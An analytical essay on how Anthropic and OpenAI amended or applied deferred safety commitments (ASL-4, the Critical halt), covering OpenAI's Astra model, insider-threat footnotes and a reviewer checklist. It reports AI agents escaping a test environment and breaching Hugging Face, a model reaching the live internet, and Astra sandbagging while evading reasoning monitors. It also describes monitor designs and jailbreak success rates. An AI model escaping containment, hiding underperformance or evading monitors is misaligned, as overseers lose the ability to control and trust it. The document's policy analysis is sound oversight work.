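Anthropic complied with the policy in force at the time. It had written the thresholds, tested the model against them and found that the model did not reach them, so the ASL-4 safeguards were not yet required.

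Whether that is enough depends on how freely a company may amend such a promise. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, noting that the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But everyone who ran that procedure belonged to the company or to a body it had set up. Obsolete also noted that, according to TIME, the trust was supposed to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, yet the company's website still listed only four directors.

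In 2023, Anthropic said to expect mostly incremental updates, such as a new safety level or slightly different evaluations. Removing a deadline seven weeks before the release that would have triggered it is a different sort of change. The timing doesn't prove that the release was the reason. On the narrow reading of the promise, Anthropic would have had little to gain from removing the deadline, since it published the thresholds in the same revision and could have kept the promise by writing down the tests it had ready by May. The company gave complexity as its reason, but its real concern may have been that the promise would be harder to keep at later levels.

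It is therefore fairest to say that Anthropic changed its commitment on evaluations before it came due. Readers who had relied on the general statement from 2023 had good reason to feel let down about the safeguards, but in the numbered commitment Anthropic had promised to define them only by a later deadline. That deadline now mattered more because it was the only remaining date by which Anthropic had to say what ASL-4 safeguards were.

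### Version 3.0 withdraws the promise

Anthropic removed that deadline as well. On 24 February 2026, 29 months after its first policy, it replaced the whole structure with version 3.0. Anthropic said in the accompanying post that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined, hoping to develop them once it better understood more capable models. It had also expected that one company would find some of the later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, difficult or impossible to achieve, and had hoped that governments would by then see the danger and help.

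In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that higher levels might require research breakthroughs, and it committed to pause if its ability to scale outran its ability to comply. The commitment did not depend on help from governments, so readers could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would stop if the safeguards proved impossible.

According to Anthropic, its policy faced three problems by 2026. Tests could not show clearly whether models had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. Governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth. The requirements at the higher levels also looked very hard for a single company to meet. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It chose instead to restructure the policy before its models reached those levels.

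Anthropic deserves credit for naming this temptation, which is the main danger of deferral, and for refusing a weak definition. A weak definition of ASL-4 would have let the company claim that it met its highest standard, and other developers might have copied that definition. But Anthropic avoided this by giving up its obligation to define ASL-4 at all. The demanding standard remains as a recommendation, so the company can fall short of it without breaking a commitment.

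Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Williams and Freund describe how it divided the old requirements:

- Anthropic commits on its own to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.
- Security against theft by states, formerly the ASL-4 security standard, is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic will "strive to advance" such recommendations.
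- The two thresholds for automated AI research have become one, which uses the old test for AI R&D-5. A model that reaches it obliges Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap.
- The affirmative case has become a recommendation that developers provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become much more likely.
- The implied commitment to pause if risks are too high has gone.

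To compensate, Anthropic promised to publish goals and regular Risk Reports. The goals are not binding, but the company will publicly grade its progress towards them. The reports, due every three to six months, must explain how a model's abilities, the threats and the active protections fit together, and address any gap between the company's measures and its recommendations for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts will review the reports with little or nothing blacked out.

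Outsiders can now compare Anthropic with a fairly demanding standard, which they could not do while the ASL-4 safeguards were undefined. But under the earlier policy, Anthropic could not train or deploy a model that required those safeguards if it had not described them. Under version 3.0, it can admit a gap in a published report and continue.

Anthropic also presented the choice as one between easy safeguards and safeguards that no company could achieve alone, but there were many options in between. It could have committed to the parts of ASL-4 within its own power, such as monitoring all internal use of its models, and left the rest to collective action. Some of its roadmap goals are measures of this kind. Williams and Freund make a similar criticism and suggest further commitments that would have been a fairly small burden, such as minimum staffing or investment for the safety goals, or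 board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability.

### Reactions to the withdrawal

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worried most about the loss of the pause commitment, which makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the company considered the danger serious. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but still justifies deployment won't have the same effect. They also feared that other developers would weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

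They still preferred the change to the alternatives. If Anthropic had honoured the commitment, it might have fallen behind its competitors and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. If it had kept the commitment but used its exception for competitors, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

That exception had grown. In 2023 it covered only extreme emergencies. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund therefore considered the pause commitment conditional all along, and had already thought a pause unlikely.

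This makes the loss smaller but doesn't remove it. Under the old exception, Anthropic could lower its safeguards only if a competitor was reckless. Under version 3.0, it starts from the lower level and adopts stronger safeguards if others do so or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards at comparable cost. If nobody goes first, Anthropic now stays at the weaker standard instead of the stricter one the old policy would have required.

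The blogger thezvi was harsher. He considered the change a breach of promises that people had relied on, and concluded that only "statements of intent" remained. He did welcome Anthropic's honesty, and thought it much better to announce the change early than to alter the policy just before a release. Anthropic had listed what had gone wrong, and he added that the company had not been proactive enough about ASL-4 and had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

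His evidence that people relied on the promise comes largely from Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes at length. Habryka reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had said that they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it, which is what the ASL-4 standard would have required. These are one person's recollections of private conversations, but Hubinger's public comments from 2023 are consistent with them. Habryka also thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, though in his view a company that is right to break a promise can still owe people an explanation of why it made the promise.

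Hubinger replied that he had claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. That is consistent with the text, which always allowed amendments. But a critic who asks when a company will pause wants to know what it will do, and knowing where the line is helps only if the company doesn't move it when it gets close.

Anthropic's defenders argued mainly that circumstances had changed. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher quoted by thezvi, wrote that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026. He thought the new commitments still mattered, particularly the promise of transparency involving third parties. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and had not been at Anthropic when it made the original commitments, argued that a company knows too little in advance to choose binding commitments wisely, and that Anthropic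 had sometimes chosen badly.

Karnofsky's argument supports deferral in general, but it fits ASL-4 less well than it seems to. Anthropic had followed it in 2023 by leaving the safeguards unwritten, so the problem was not that it had specified the wrong ones. The default rule still bound the company, and that rule became a problem because the safeguards looked too difficult.

### After version 3.0

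Anthropic kept revising the policy, putting version 3.1 into effect on 2 April 2026 and reaching version 3.4 by 8 July. Both versions keep the layout of version 3.0, with recommendations for the industry first, followed by the roadmap, the Risk Reports and governance. The AI Safety Levels, which once organised the whole policy, are covered in an appendix of notes.

The withdrawal matters most for automated AI research, where version 3.0 kept the old test for AI R&D-5 but dropped the requirements attached to it. In version 2.2, Anthropic had required at least ASL-4 security at that threshold and promised to describe the safeguards before training or deploying a model that reached it. The test also counted acceleration that Anthropic projected but had not yet observed. If Anthropic expected a model to cause such acceleration, version 2.2 would have required it to finish describing ASL-4 security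 first, or to argue that its exception for competitors applied. Under version 3.0, it would only have to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap.

### The comparison with ASL-3

By contrast, Anthropic specified its ASL-3 safeguards in September 2023 and activated them about 20 months later. Anthropic says the written standard made safeguards a requirement for launching models, and that it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous content to comply. In version 2.2, it expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related areas. Even Obsolete acknowledged that the company appeared to be following through on most of its commitments and had put substantial protections in place before it was sure they were necessary.

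So Anthropic built the safeguards it had written down early, and withdrew its commitment to the ones it had left for later. This is what one would expect if early definitions help companies to prepare and make promises harder to abandon. But there are several other explanations:

- ASL-3 was easier. Its security had to stop criminals and terrorists, while ASL-4 security had to stop states. Anthropic could specify ASL-3 in 2023 partly because the measures were familiar, and familiar measures are also easier to build.
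- Circumstances changed. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025 and withdrew ASL-4 in 2026, when it had less hope of government help and, by its own account, feared falling behind.
- ASL-4 never clearly came due. Anthropic withdrew the standard before it had a released model that it judged to need it, so nobody knows what it would have done at the threshold.
- Anthropic rewrote ASL-3 along the way. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced many specific measures with broader objectives, so the standard it activated was not quite the one it had published 20 months before.

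There are also only two levels to compare, both at one company, and much of the evidence that ASL-3 worked comes from that company.

The affirmative case for automated research helps a little to distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic had specified its contents in March 2025 and could have written it without help from governments or competitors. Version 3.0 still turned this commitment into a recommendation too, before the case was due, so a written definition wasn't enough to protect it. The difficulty of stopping state hackers can't explain that change. Perhaps Anthropic doubted that it could honestly show the risks to be acceptable, or perhaps it thought the Risk Reports would cover the same ground, as Williams and Freund suggest they may in part.

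## What OpenAI did when a model reached a level without written safeguards

Anthropic's promise to stop at ASL-4 was never tested. OpenAI had made a similar promise about its highest capability threshold, and that promise was still in force when its model Astra reached the threshold in 2026.

### A halt in place of safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on 15 April of that year, sets High and Critical thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A High model makes an existing danger significantly worse, while a Critical model could create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

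- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a general goal

For High models, OpenAI listed the security practices it would require. It also gave examples of safeguards against misuse and against harmful acts by the model itself, with ways to test them. It wrote no such list for Critical models. In all three areas, it committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

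This default rule came with most of the other parts of a deferral clause, though some were weak. OpenAI would start work on safeguards once a model appeared likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. It "expected" to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but didn't commit to doing so. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decisions after hearing from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI promised to publish information about the safeguards on its most capable released models, but it didn't promise to publish the Critical standard itself.

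On a literal reading, the halt ends when OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if it hasn't built them. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm while a Critical model is still in development. The company therefore had to specify the safeguards and also have adequate ones in place.

### How the 2023 version differed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was stricter about timing. It allowed OpenAI to develop a model further only if the risk remaining after safeguards was High or lower. This rule applied as soon as a model reached the Critical level or OpenAI forecast that it would, and the safeguards had to be ready by the time the model reached that level. The framework exempted work that made models safer.

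The company even worked through a case that resembles Astra's, in which staff discover a better prompting technique and project that cyber risk will become Critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. The chief executive accepts the forecast, and training stops before anyone has a Critical model. It stays stopped until safeguards bring the remaining risk down to High. If OpenAI can find qualified auditors, they confirm this reduction before any development that would take the model to Critical.

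OpenAI didn't list Critical safeguards in 2023 either, but it had a test for ending the halt. Staff would run the same evaluations on the protected model and see whether its score had fallen from Critical to High. In 2025, OpenAI dropped this method and called it flawed. A model trained to refuse can score low on such a test even if a determined attacker could still get it to help. Instead, staff would assess how well each safeguard worked and judge whether the safeguards together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that this phrase conveys very little because it would fit any level of dangerous capability.

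A change in 2025 made the halt more likely. The first route to Critical had required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", and OpenAI replaced that phrase with "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under the old wording, OpenAI could have argued in 2026 that Astra did not meet that condition. But OpenAI also gave less priority to safety drills, which it had planned to hold at least once a year so that staff could practise for fast-moving emergencies.

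### From 7 August to 3 September 2026

When OpenAI discovered how capable Astra was, it was already responding to another incident, in which Astra played no part. In July, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do.

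On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and expert assessments. It was introducing stricter security, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better encryption of the model's weights. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

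Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, although the framework used the word "halt".

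On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown in more detail. The company had paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and test its safeguards. Some training and testing of Astra already met the new requirements, but a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused.

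On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run, which was for a future version of Astra, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. This was 21 days after it first disclosed that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

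In the same announcement, OpenAI described Astra's safeguards and judged them sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) recorded that the company released the model two days later, on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* had reported that only a small group of testers would at first have access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions. It took 27 days to get from the first warning to the release.

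### The safeguards and their results

OpenAI designed the safeguards to guard against people using Astra for cyberattacks and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. Astra could take such actions even if it never left the company, so OpenAI strengthened its training and test environments as well as the released product. It isolated the computers where models run code, limited their connections to the internet and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. New versions of Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely.

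Of the measures with a published figure, monitoring required the most additional computing power. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, although the figure varies widely.

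OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. This default rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI already required the monitoring for training and tests with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model rated High. From 7 August, it also required it for all use of Astra with tools.

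Against misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal rate of 91.5% still leaves room for a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once:

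1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker also has to get past OpenAI's filters and its checks on suspicious accounts. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives more than 99%, so the improvement is still large, though some of it may come from the choice of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company generated one fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat its earlier models, which should make those models look worse. If the 91.5% comes from a similar set, the comparison overstates Astra's improvement.

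OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident and added decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

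This warning matters because Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test and hide it, a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, whereas it caught nearly all cases with GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack on a decoy target, but OpenAI conceded that it probably could not reliably detect secret underperformance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra independently and found that it had abilities that could help it evade monitoring.

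OpenAI got most of its worrying results by instructing Astra to evade its monitors, so the results show what Astra could do more than what it tends to do. But if a future model can hide its abilities in a test, a company may not notice that the model has reached a threshold, and so would not begin a halt.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt

OpenAI clearly slowed its work and improved its protections. Whether it also complied with the halt clause depends on when the duty to halt began, which work had to stop, and whether the company had specified a Critical standard before continuing.

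#### When the duty began

OpenAI tied the duty to halt to Critical capability itself, so, read literally, the duty began only when the company determined that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI announced that determination and the safeguards together on 1 September. On this reading, the clause required hardly any interruption, because the company could say that it had already specified the safeguards when the duty began.

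There are good reasons to count from 7 August instead. In its Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document on compliance with Californian and European rules, OpenAI (2026) wrote in May 2026 that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It was doing the same with Astra in biology, applying High safeguards as a precaution. Astra is also unlikely to have gained all its dangerous abilities between early August and 1 September, so the risk during development was probably much the same on both dates.

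OpenAI could reply that it was describing past practice and had not promised to do the same at every threshold, least of all at Critical, where the precaution would mean a halt. On 7 August, it applied new restrictions to Astra but did not stop all work on it.

#### What had to stop

"Further development" could mean all training of advanced models at OpenAI, all work that makes Astra or its successors more capable, or only work that lacks adequate protection. The first meaning seems too broad for a clause about what a particular model can do, and in 2023 OpenAI had written explicitly that "that model" needed safeguards before the company could continue. The second is the most natural reading of a promise to halt development, but OpenAI did not fully halt such work, since some training of Astra was still going on as of 18 August. Part of that training may have been safety work, which the company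 moved to the new environments first. The 2025 framework does not explicitly exempt safety work, but a halt that prevented OpenAI from making Astra safer would defeat its own purpose.

The two-week pause is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems. OpenAI said in September that it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to make its training infrastructure more secure, so it might have paused it even if Astra had been nowhere near Critical. The measures it tied directly to the 7 August finding were narrower. It paused Astra work that didn't meet the new requirements and monitored all Astra use with tools.

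The hold on the largest run is better evidence. It concerned future versions of Astra, continued for three weeks after the warning, and ended only when the new requirements were in place. Even here, the Hugging Face incident makes it hard to tell how much of the delay the clause caused.

#### Whether a Critical standard existed

OpenAI's best defence is that it specified the necessary safeguards before continuing each piece of work. While a model stays inside the company, the main dangers are theft of the model and harmful acts by the model or staff. OpenAI outlined protections against these on 7 August and described them more fully on 18 August. Customers can misuse the model only once they have access to it, and OpenAI described safeguards against such misuse before the release. If these descriptions amount to a Critical standard, the company was entitled to continue any work that complied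 with them.

But a description of one model's safeguards doesn't necessarily let anyone decide whether the next model passes, as a standard should. OpenAI came closest to a standard on 1 September, when it set out what it needed for models with "Astra's level of cybersecurity capabilities". The safeguards must robustly prevent malicious people from using the model to attack well-protected systems, and they must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. Outsiders can apply these objectives to later models, but the announcement doesn't include a pass mark. If the next Critical model refused only 85% of the jailbreaks, nobody could tell from the announcement whether OpenAI should release it. The company's overall test was still whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is also its test for High.

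OpenAI may have had a more exact standard internally. Its framework calls for a Safeguards Report that lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the evidence that the protection works. The framework also doesn't make clear whether "specified" means "published". OpenAI could therefore have complied fully in a way that outsiders couldn't confirm.

However, OpenAI did not update the framework before a model reached Critical, although it had expected to. On 18 August, when it suspected that Astra was Critical, it was still promising to revise the framework. It had treated a model as High in cybersecurity about seven months before it confirmed that one had reached Critical, so it had some time to write at least the objectives of a Critical standard. In its August and September announcements, OpenAI didn't rely on the separate clause that allows it to lower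 safeguards when rivals do.

The table shows how the result depends on the reading.

| What the promise required | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all work on Astra's capabilities from 7 August until a standard exists | Paused much of the work but continued some training | Probably not kept, unless the August measures count as the standard |
| Stop only work that lacks the new protections | Paused such work, by its own account | Kept |
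| Stop once OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical, until it has specified safeguards | Announced the finding and the safeguards together | Kept, if the description counts as a standard |
| Add a Critical standard to the framework before continuing | Restarted its largest run on 28 August without one | Not kept, though the clause doesn't clearly require this |

OpenAI in effect replaced the halt with a slowdown under stricter conditions. This may have been a reasonable way to manage the risk, and it seems to have been expensive. But someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would have expected more work to stop, and would probably have expected to see the missing standard before work resumed. Instead, OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it told the public that Astra was Critical and described the full set of safeguards.

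### Criticism and OpenAI's answers

An assessment published in 2025 criticised OpenAI for beginning its halt only after a model passes the Critical threshold. The Hugging Face incident strengthened this criticism, because a model that OpenAI had not designated as Critical compromised a real company. A halt at Critical would not have prevented this, even if OpenAI had observed it perfectly, but better protections at High or a more cautious estimate of the model's capabilities could have.

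Constantin reported that OpenAI thinks the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained to reporters why nobody had monitored the model that escaped: "For AI, you should expect the unexpected". This is a good reason to put protections in place early. It also shows a weakness in the halt clause, which applies only once OpenAI recognises that a model is dangerous.

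OpenAI answered that its normal safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Axios noted that the company had switched them off as part of its test procedure. OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, since OpenAI had already studied that attack when it ran the replay.

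OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions on Astra would block some legitimate security work and could interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters that the abilities that help defenders could also make attackers more effective without appropriate safeguards. OpenAI therefore started with tighter restrictions than it ultimately wants and plans to widen access for defenders later. This is the right order if the company is unsure how well its safeguards work, because an attack can't be undone.

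### The later pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, a training run tested OpenAI's protections under less artificial conditions. The model reached the live internet through a mistake in the settings of the system that looks up internet addresses. Business Today reported that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

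The monitoring therefore worked in a real incident, but the isolation had failed. OpenAI had written in August that it had designed its new network controls so that compromising a single workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet. The September failure may have involved a different kind of weakness, but it shows why someone had to test the controls, and not just read OpenAI's description of them, to determine whether they met a Critical standard.

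OpenAI then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says that OpenAI stated the suspension put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. This pause seems to have been broader than the one in August, when smaller training runs and some work on Astra continued. OpenAI was evidently able to stop much of its most advanced work when it thought this necessary.

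However, the September pause followed a visible failure, while the halt clause was meant to apply before anything went wrong. Managers can more easily justify stopping when a model has just escaped onto the internet than when it has only scored well on a test of dangerous capabilities. The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will stop after an incident, but weaker evidence that it would stop because a model had crossed a threshold.

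OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of the model. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, gives this as an example of what the company does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI can withhold a model from customers while continuing to develop it, so the decision doesn't show how the company interprets its clause. But it does suggest that OpenAI doesn't just set requirements that its newest model already meets.

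By November, OpenAI was describing something closer to a general standard. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before its release. OpenAI had also started using safety cases and decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It continuously tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. It assesses the protections at each stage against the model's capabilities and access, and relies more on isolation during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment.

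These rules go further than the Astra announcement because they also apply to later models. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, more than three months after promising one. The April 2025 clause, which requires a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, therefore seems to have remained the official text even after OpenAI released a Critical model.

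InfoCom reported on 1 December that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed that all AI developers prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. This resembles OpenAI's 2023 rule more than its 2025 clause, since developers would have to act before a model reached the limit. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

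They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and partly on other evaluations. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between developers and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A limit based mainly on perplexity could therefore fail in the same way as a safety buffer based on effective compute.

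For the first limit, OpenAI proposed criteria that focus on whether people can monitor the model. It had found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. Astra, which the company released after judging its safeguards sufficient, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

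## Checking that a later definition was not bent to suit the model

Anthropic withdrew its promise about ASL-4 evaluations before the promise came due, and OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical on the same day that it described the full safeguards. A company may change or complete its terms late because it has learned something or because stricter terms would be inconvenient. Outsiders can't know its motives, but they can compare the published versions of its framework and ask six questions.

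### Six questions for a reviewer

| Question | What a "yes" shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company write the definition before it knew the model's test results? | It didn't fit the definition to those results | That the definition is strict enough, or that the company hadn't guessed the results |
| Is the definition at least as strict as the earlier text or sketch? | The company didn't lower its requirement | That the earlier requirement was the right one |
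| Does the company cite evidence it didn't have before? | It may have changed its mind for a good reason | That the evidence is sound or complete |
| Did it announce the change plainly? | Outsiders had a chance to object | That the change was justified |
| Did somebody with no stake in the release approve it? | The people who wanted the release couldn't change the terms alone | That the approver knew enough to refuse |
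| Did an outside reviewer examine the change itself? | Somebody without the company's incentives checked the reasoning | That the reviewer saw everything, or that the company took the advice |

It is hard to tell whether a company had a model's test results when it wrote the definition, because companies publish the dates of their frameworks but rarely those of their tests. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and decide within about a month of finding that a model was notably more capable than its predecessor. A company that changes its policy in the last weeks before a release therefore probably has at least some of the results. It may also have a good idea of them much earlier from the previous model.

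A reviewer should also ask what the company knew about its own protections. A security team that finds a gap in its defences can propose a narrower requirement without looking at any tests of the model. A definition can therefore be bent to suit the company's existing safeguards even before anyone knows how dangerous the model is.

To judge whether a definition has become weaker, the reviewer has to compare both the measures and the result they must achieve. A company can keep every measure and still promise less, for instance by removing a type of attacker from the list of those it must stop. If the company never published an earlier version, as with OpenAI's Critical safeguards, the reviewer cannot make this comparison.

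A simple test for the third question is whether the company could have given the same explanation when it wrote the old version. If so, it has reconsidered an old argument rather than responded to new evidence. The new view may still be correct, since people do notice mistakes in their earlier reasoning. But a company that notices such a mistake just before a release should expect more doubt than one that notices it a year earlier.

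An announcement is most useful if the company also admits where it fell short of the old terms, as Anthropic did in October 2024. It disclosed that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer. In the same update, it relaxed its rules on the interval and the buffer. Because of the disclosure, readers could consider whether Anthropic had relaxed the rules to excuse its lapses, and weigh those lapses against its stated reason for the longer interval, which was that frequent testing had produced rushed work.

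The question of who approved a change has to cover who proposed it as well. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, proposed changes to the board. They also decided whether the company had met the required safeguards and whether to release the model. The board had to approve a change and consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the proposal came from the people who would otherwise have had to report that the model wasn't ready.

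Outside review is easy to overestimate, because the reviewer may not have examined whether the definition was bent to suit the model. Anthropic promised to commission a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that the board had approved a weaker standard without judging whether it should be weaker.

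The answers matter mostly in combination. A company that makes its definition stricter just before a release has little to explain. If it weakens the definition late and cites nothing new, it should either show that it had also met the old definition or admit that it hadn't. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which is fair because only it has the records.

### A footnote eight days before Claude Opus 4

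Anthropic's May 2025 change to its ASL-3 security standard is a good test of the procedure because both versions are public and the change is only a few lines long. The standard requires the company to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal a model's weights. Its list of relevant attackers includes criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. In version 2.2, Anthropic rewrote the footnote that limits what it has to do about employees.

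| | Anthropic, version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Anthropic, version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Must guard against | Most insider risk | "Basic" insider risk, from people without access to systems that process model weights |
| Need not guard against | Highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | Any insider compromised by a state, and any insider who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access |

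Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May.

#### What Anthropic knew

Anthropic had been preparing for ASL-3 for some time. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had shown some improvement on tests related to biological weapons. After launching that model, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next frontier model, even if it had not yet established that the model needed them.

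Anthropic therefore very probably knew, when it changed the footnote, that it would soon have to meet the ASL-3 security standard. It must also have known its defences fairly well, since it was about to launch with them. Whether it had finished testing Claude Opus 4 matters less, because it had already planned to use ASL-3 whatever the tests showed. The change came too late for its timing to count in Anthropic's favour, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the company would have failed the old standard.

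#### Whether the standard became weaker

The new wording is clearly weaker. Under version 2.1, Anthropic normally had to guard against an insider such as an engineer who could log in to the systems that process the weights, unless a state had compromised that engineer and the threat was highly sophisticated. Under version 2.2, the same engineer is out of scope, even if acting alone for money. Anthropic must now guard only against people without access to those systems, who would find theft hardest.

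The measures look different. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding description of its planned ASL-3 security. It planned to replace lasting, high-privilege access to the model weights with temporary access, which staff would get only after justifying the request and obtaining approval. It also planned an insider threat programme and simulated attacks by insiders.

Much of this survived. At the launch, Anthropic described a system in which any employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. The company's new limits on outgoing data would slow a thief with valid credentials too.

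These controls apply to exactly the people the new footnote excludes, so Anthropic had not stopped protecting itself against them. But it no longer had to show that the protection was good enough, and it could later weaken these controls without necessarily breaching the standard.

#### The company's reason

In its change log, Anthropic gave a separate argument for the change at each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For chemical and biological weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people gaining access to an unprotected model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a reliable jailbreak than through theft. Relatively few employees might be able to steal the model, so they did not significantly affect the risk.

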